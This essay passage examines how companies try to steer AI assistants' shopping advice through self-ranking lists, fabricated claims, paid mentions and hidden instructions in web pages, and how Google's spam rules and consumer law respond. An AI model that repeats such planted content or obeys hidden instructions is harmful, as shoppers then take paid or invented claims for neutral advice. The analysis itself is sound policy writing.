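Reading customer reviews can help users resist misleading AI advice, especially if they read the reviews before asking the AI. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real Amazon products with AI summaries of the reviews. The researchers had rewritten some of the summaries to reverse their meaning. The summaries changed how people felt about the products and whether they intended to buy them, especially when people saw the summaries before the reviews. When a summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. They said the reviews were more helpful, even when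 the summary had swayed them more. But the participants were choosing for an imaginary friend and spent no money.

Advice doesn't always have an effect when real money is involved. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. They preferred an AI's advice to a person's, but neither changed how much they gave. People probably have firmer views about giving to charity than about which of two unfamiliar books to read.

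### Why companies should be able to answer back

Even if companies didn't try to influence AI answers, the answers would still depend on whatever else was on the web. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 35 percent of AI Overviews with sources listed Reddit and 30 percent listed YouTube. Forum users often give honest advice that no manufacturer would, but they can also be wrong or out of date, and nobody is responsible for correcting them. Companies such as the neobank at least have a reason to correct mistakes.

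Small companies have the strongest case for trying to influence AI answers. Without other information, the models Chu and Hou tested recommended the famous brand every time, but a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough for an unknown brand to win half of the direct comparisons. A good new product can therefore compete if someone publishes accurate information about it and the assistant has access to it, and shoppers benefit when they hear about a better product.

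However, companies have little reason to correct errors that benefit them. Rivals may correct some of these errors, as Torvo would gladly point out that Halden's soles wear out early. But no shoemaker has a reason to correct a mistake that benefits all of them, such as advice to replace running shoes more often than necessary. Users still need independent reviewers to correct mistakes like that.

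### Google's spam rules

Google's rules cover unpaid influence, where the brand pays the assistant's owner nothing. In May 2026 Google reworded its spam policies to make this explicit, according to Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

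Google's named spam offences include hidden text, pages produced in bulk to influence rankings, and payment for links that pass on ranking credit, including giving somebody a product in exchange for a write-up with a link. But an AI answer can pick up a brand's name from an article that contains no link, so a paid mention could avoid the rule on links and still get the brand into AI answers. Google would have to treat it as manipulation under the general definition of spam. Self-ranking lists aren't a named offence either, though Google can act against any kind of spam it finds.

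The same policy forbids automated queries to Google Search without permission, including checks on rankings. Companies that track AI Overviews may therefore need Google's consent to collect data.

Enforcement became more visible during 2026. *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, by the SEO consultant Lily Ray, reported early signs that sites with many self-ranking lists were losing search visibility, after a period in which the lists had worked very well. In April a Google spokesperson said the company knew about the lists and had protections against manipulation in both Search and Gemini (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles*, 2026). In June Google rolled out a spam update over two days and called it normal (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google June 2026 Spam Update Has Finished Rolling Out*, 2026). Another update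 seems to have hit mass-produced AI text (Montti, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, 2026).

By October, AI Overviews were citing self-ranking lists 38 percent less, according to Lily Ray's figures in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026). Of the AI answers that did cite one, 83 percent left out the brand that wrote it. If that is typical, many companies have been promoting their competitors with their own lists. These are one consultant's figures, and Google's citations change a lot anyway, so the spam rules may not explain the whole drop.

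Google's staff keep warning companies against the tactic. In November the company told marketing chiefs to stop publishing "top 10" lists (Southern, 2026, *Google Told CMOs To Stop 'Top 10' Listicles. Here's Its Example*). Mueller said in an interview that Google's systems will eventually catch up with such tricks (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). This suggests that some of them still work.

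Fabricated claims are hard to catch, partly because an invented clinical trial looks much like a real one until somebody looks it up. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites a Cornell Tech paper on the problems of enforcing the rules at the source.

Google's protection is also weaker in Europe for one practice. Companies sometimes place articles on a trusted website mainly to benefit from its good ranking. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), Google may rank the section containing these articles separately from the rest of the site in the European Economic Area, but since 30 August, after talks with the European Commission, it no longer applies the penalty there that it uses elsewhere.

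None of these rules covers other companies' assistants. Chen and Koudas found that nearly all the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top results, so a page that Google has demoted could still shape ChatGPT's answers.

### Labels and consumer law

Ad labels don't cover influence that brands gain without buying ads. Chu and Hou report that when OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it put them below the answer with a clear label and said they didn't affect the answer. The label shows shoppers that a brand paid OpenAI. If the brand pays an AEO company instead, the result appears in the unlabelled answer above the ads, where shoppers are more likely to trust it.

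Consumer law reaches further because it covers misleading conduct by a company, whether or not the company pays for an ad. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces rules on endorsements. Search Engine Land, applying the FTC's guidance to self-ranking lists, says a company may include its own product in a comparison, but the legal risk grows if the company implies that it is objective, reviews products it hasn't tried, or fails to disclose its interest. A 2024 FTC rule bans fake reviews and forbids companies from presenting review sites they control as independent.

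The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake consumer reviews and paid editorial content that doesn't make the payment clear. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has similar bans, and the UK's competition authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

In all three places, the law can cover an invented trial or secretly paid praise even if the company never paid the assistant's owner. It doesn't cover true information that a company publishes under its own name, and most users wouldn't want it to. It is less clear how the law applies to text that only a machine reads. A regulator would have to show that a hidden instruction misled the shopper through the assistant.

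Assistants can also omit disclosures. A magazine that labels an article about Halden as sponsored has done what the law requires, but an assistant may use the article in its answer without the label. The shopper then reads paid praise as neutral advice, although nobody has hidden anything. Only the assistant's owner can fix this omission.

OpenAI may soon have to take more responsibility for such problems in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, which applies stricter rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It is the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Slaughter and May, another law firm, says ChatGPT must comply by January 2027.

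The Act regulates OpenAI, not the brands, so it affects unpaid influence only indirectly. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, OpenAI's new duties cover systemic risks, including risks to online shoppers, and it must allow independent audits and give researchers access to data. Researchers could use that data to check how often manipulated pages change ChatGPT's answers, which outsiders can now only estimate.
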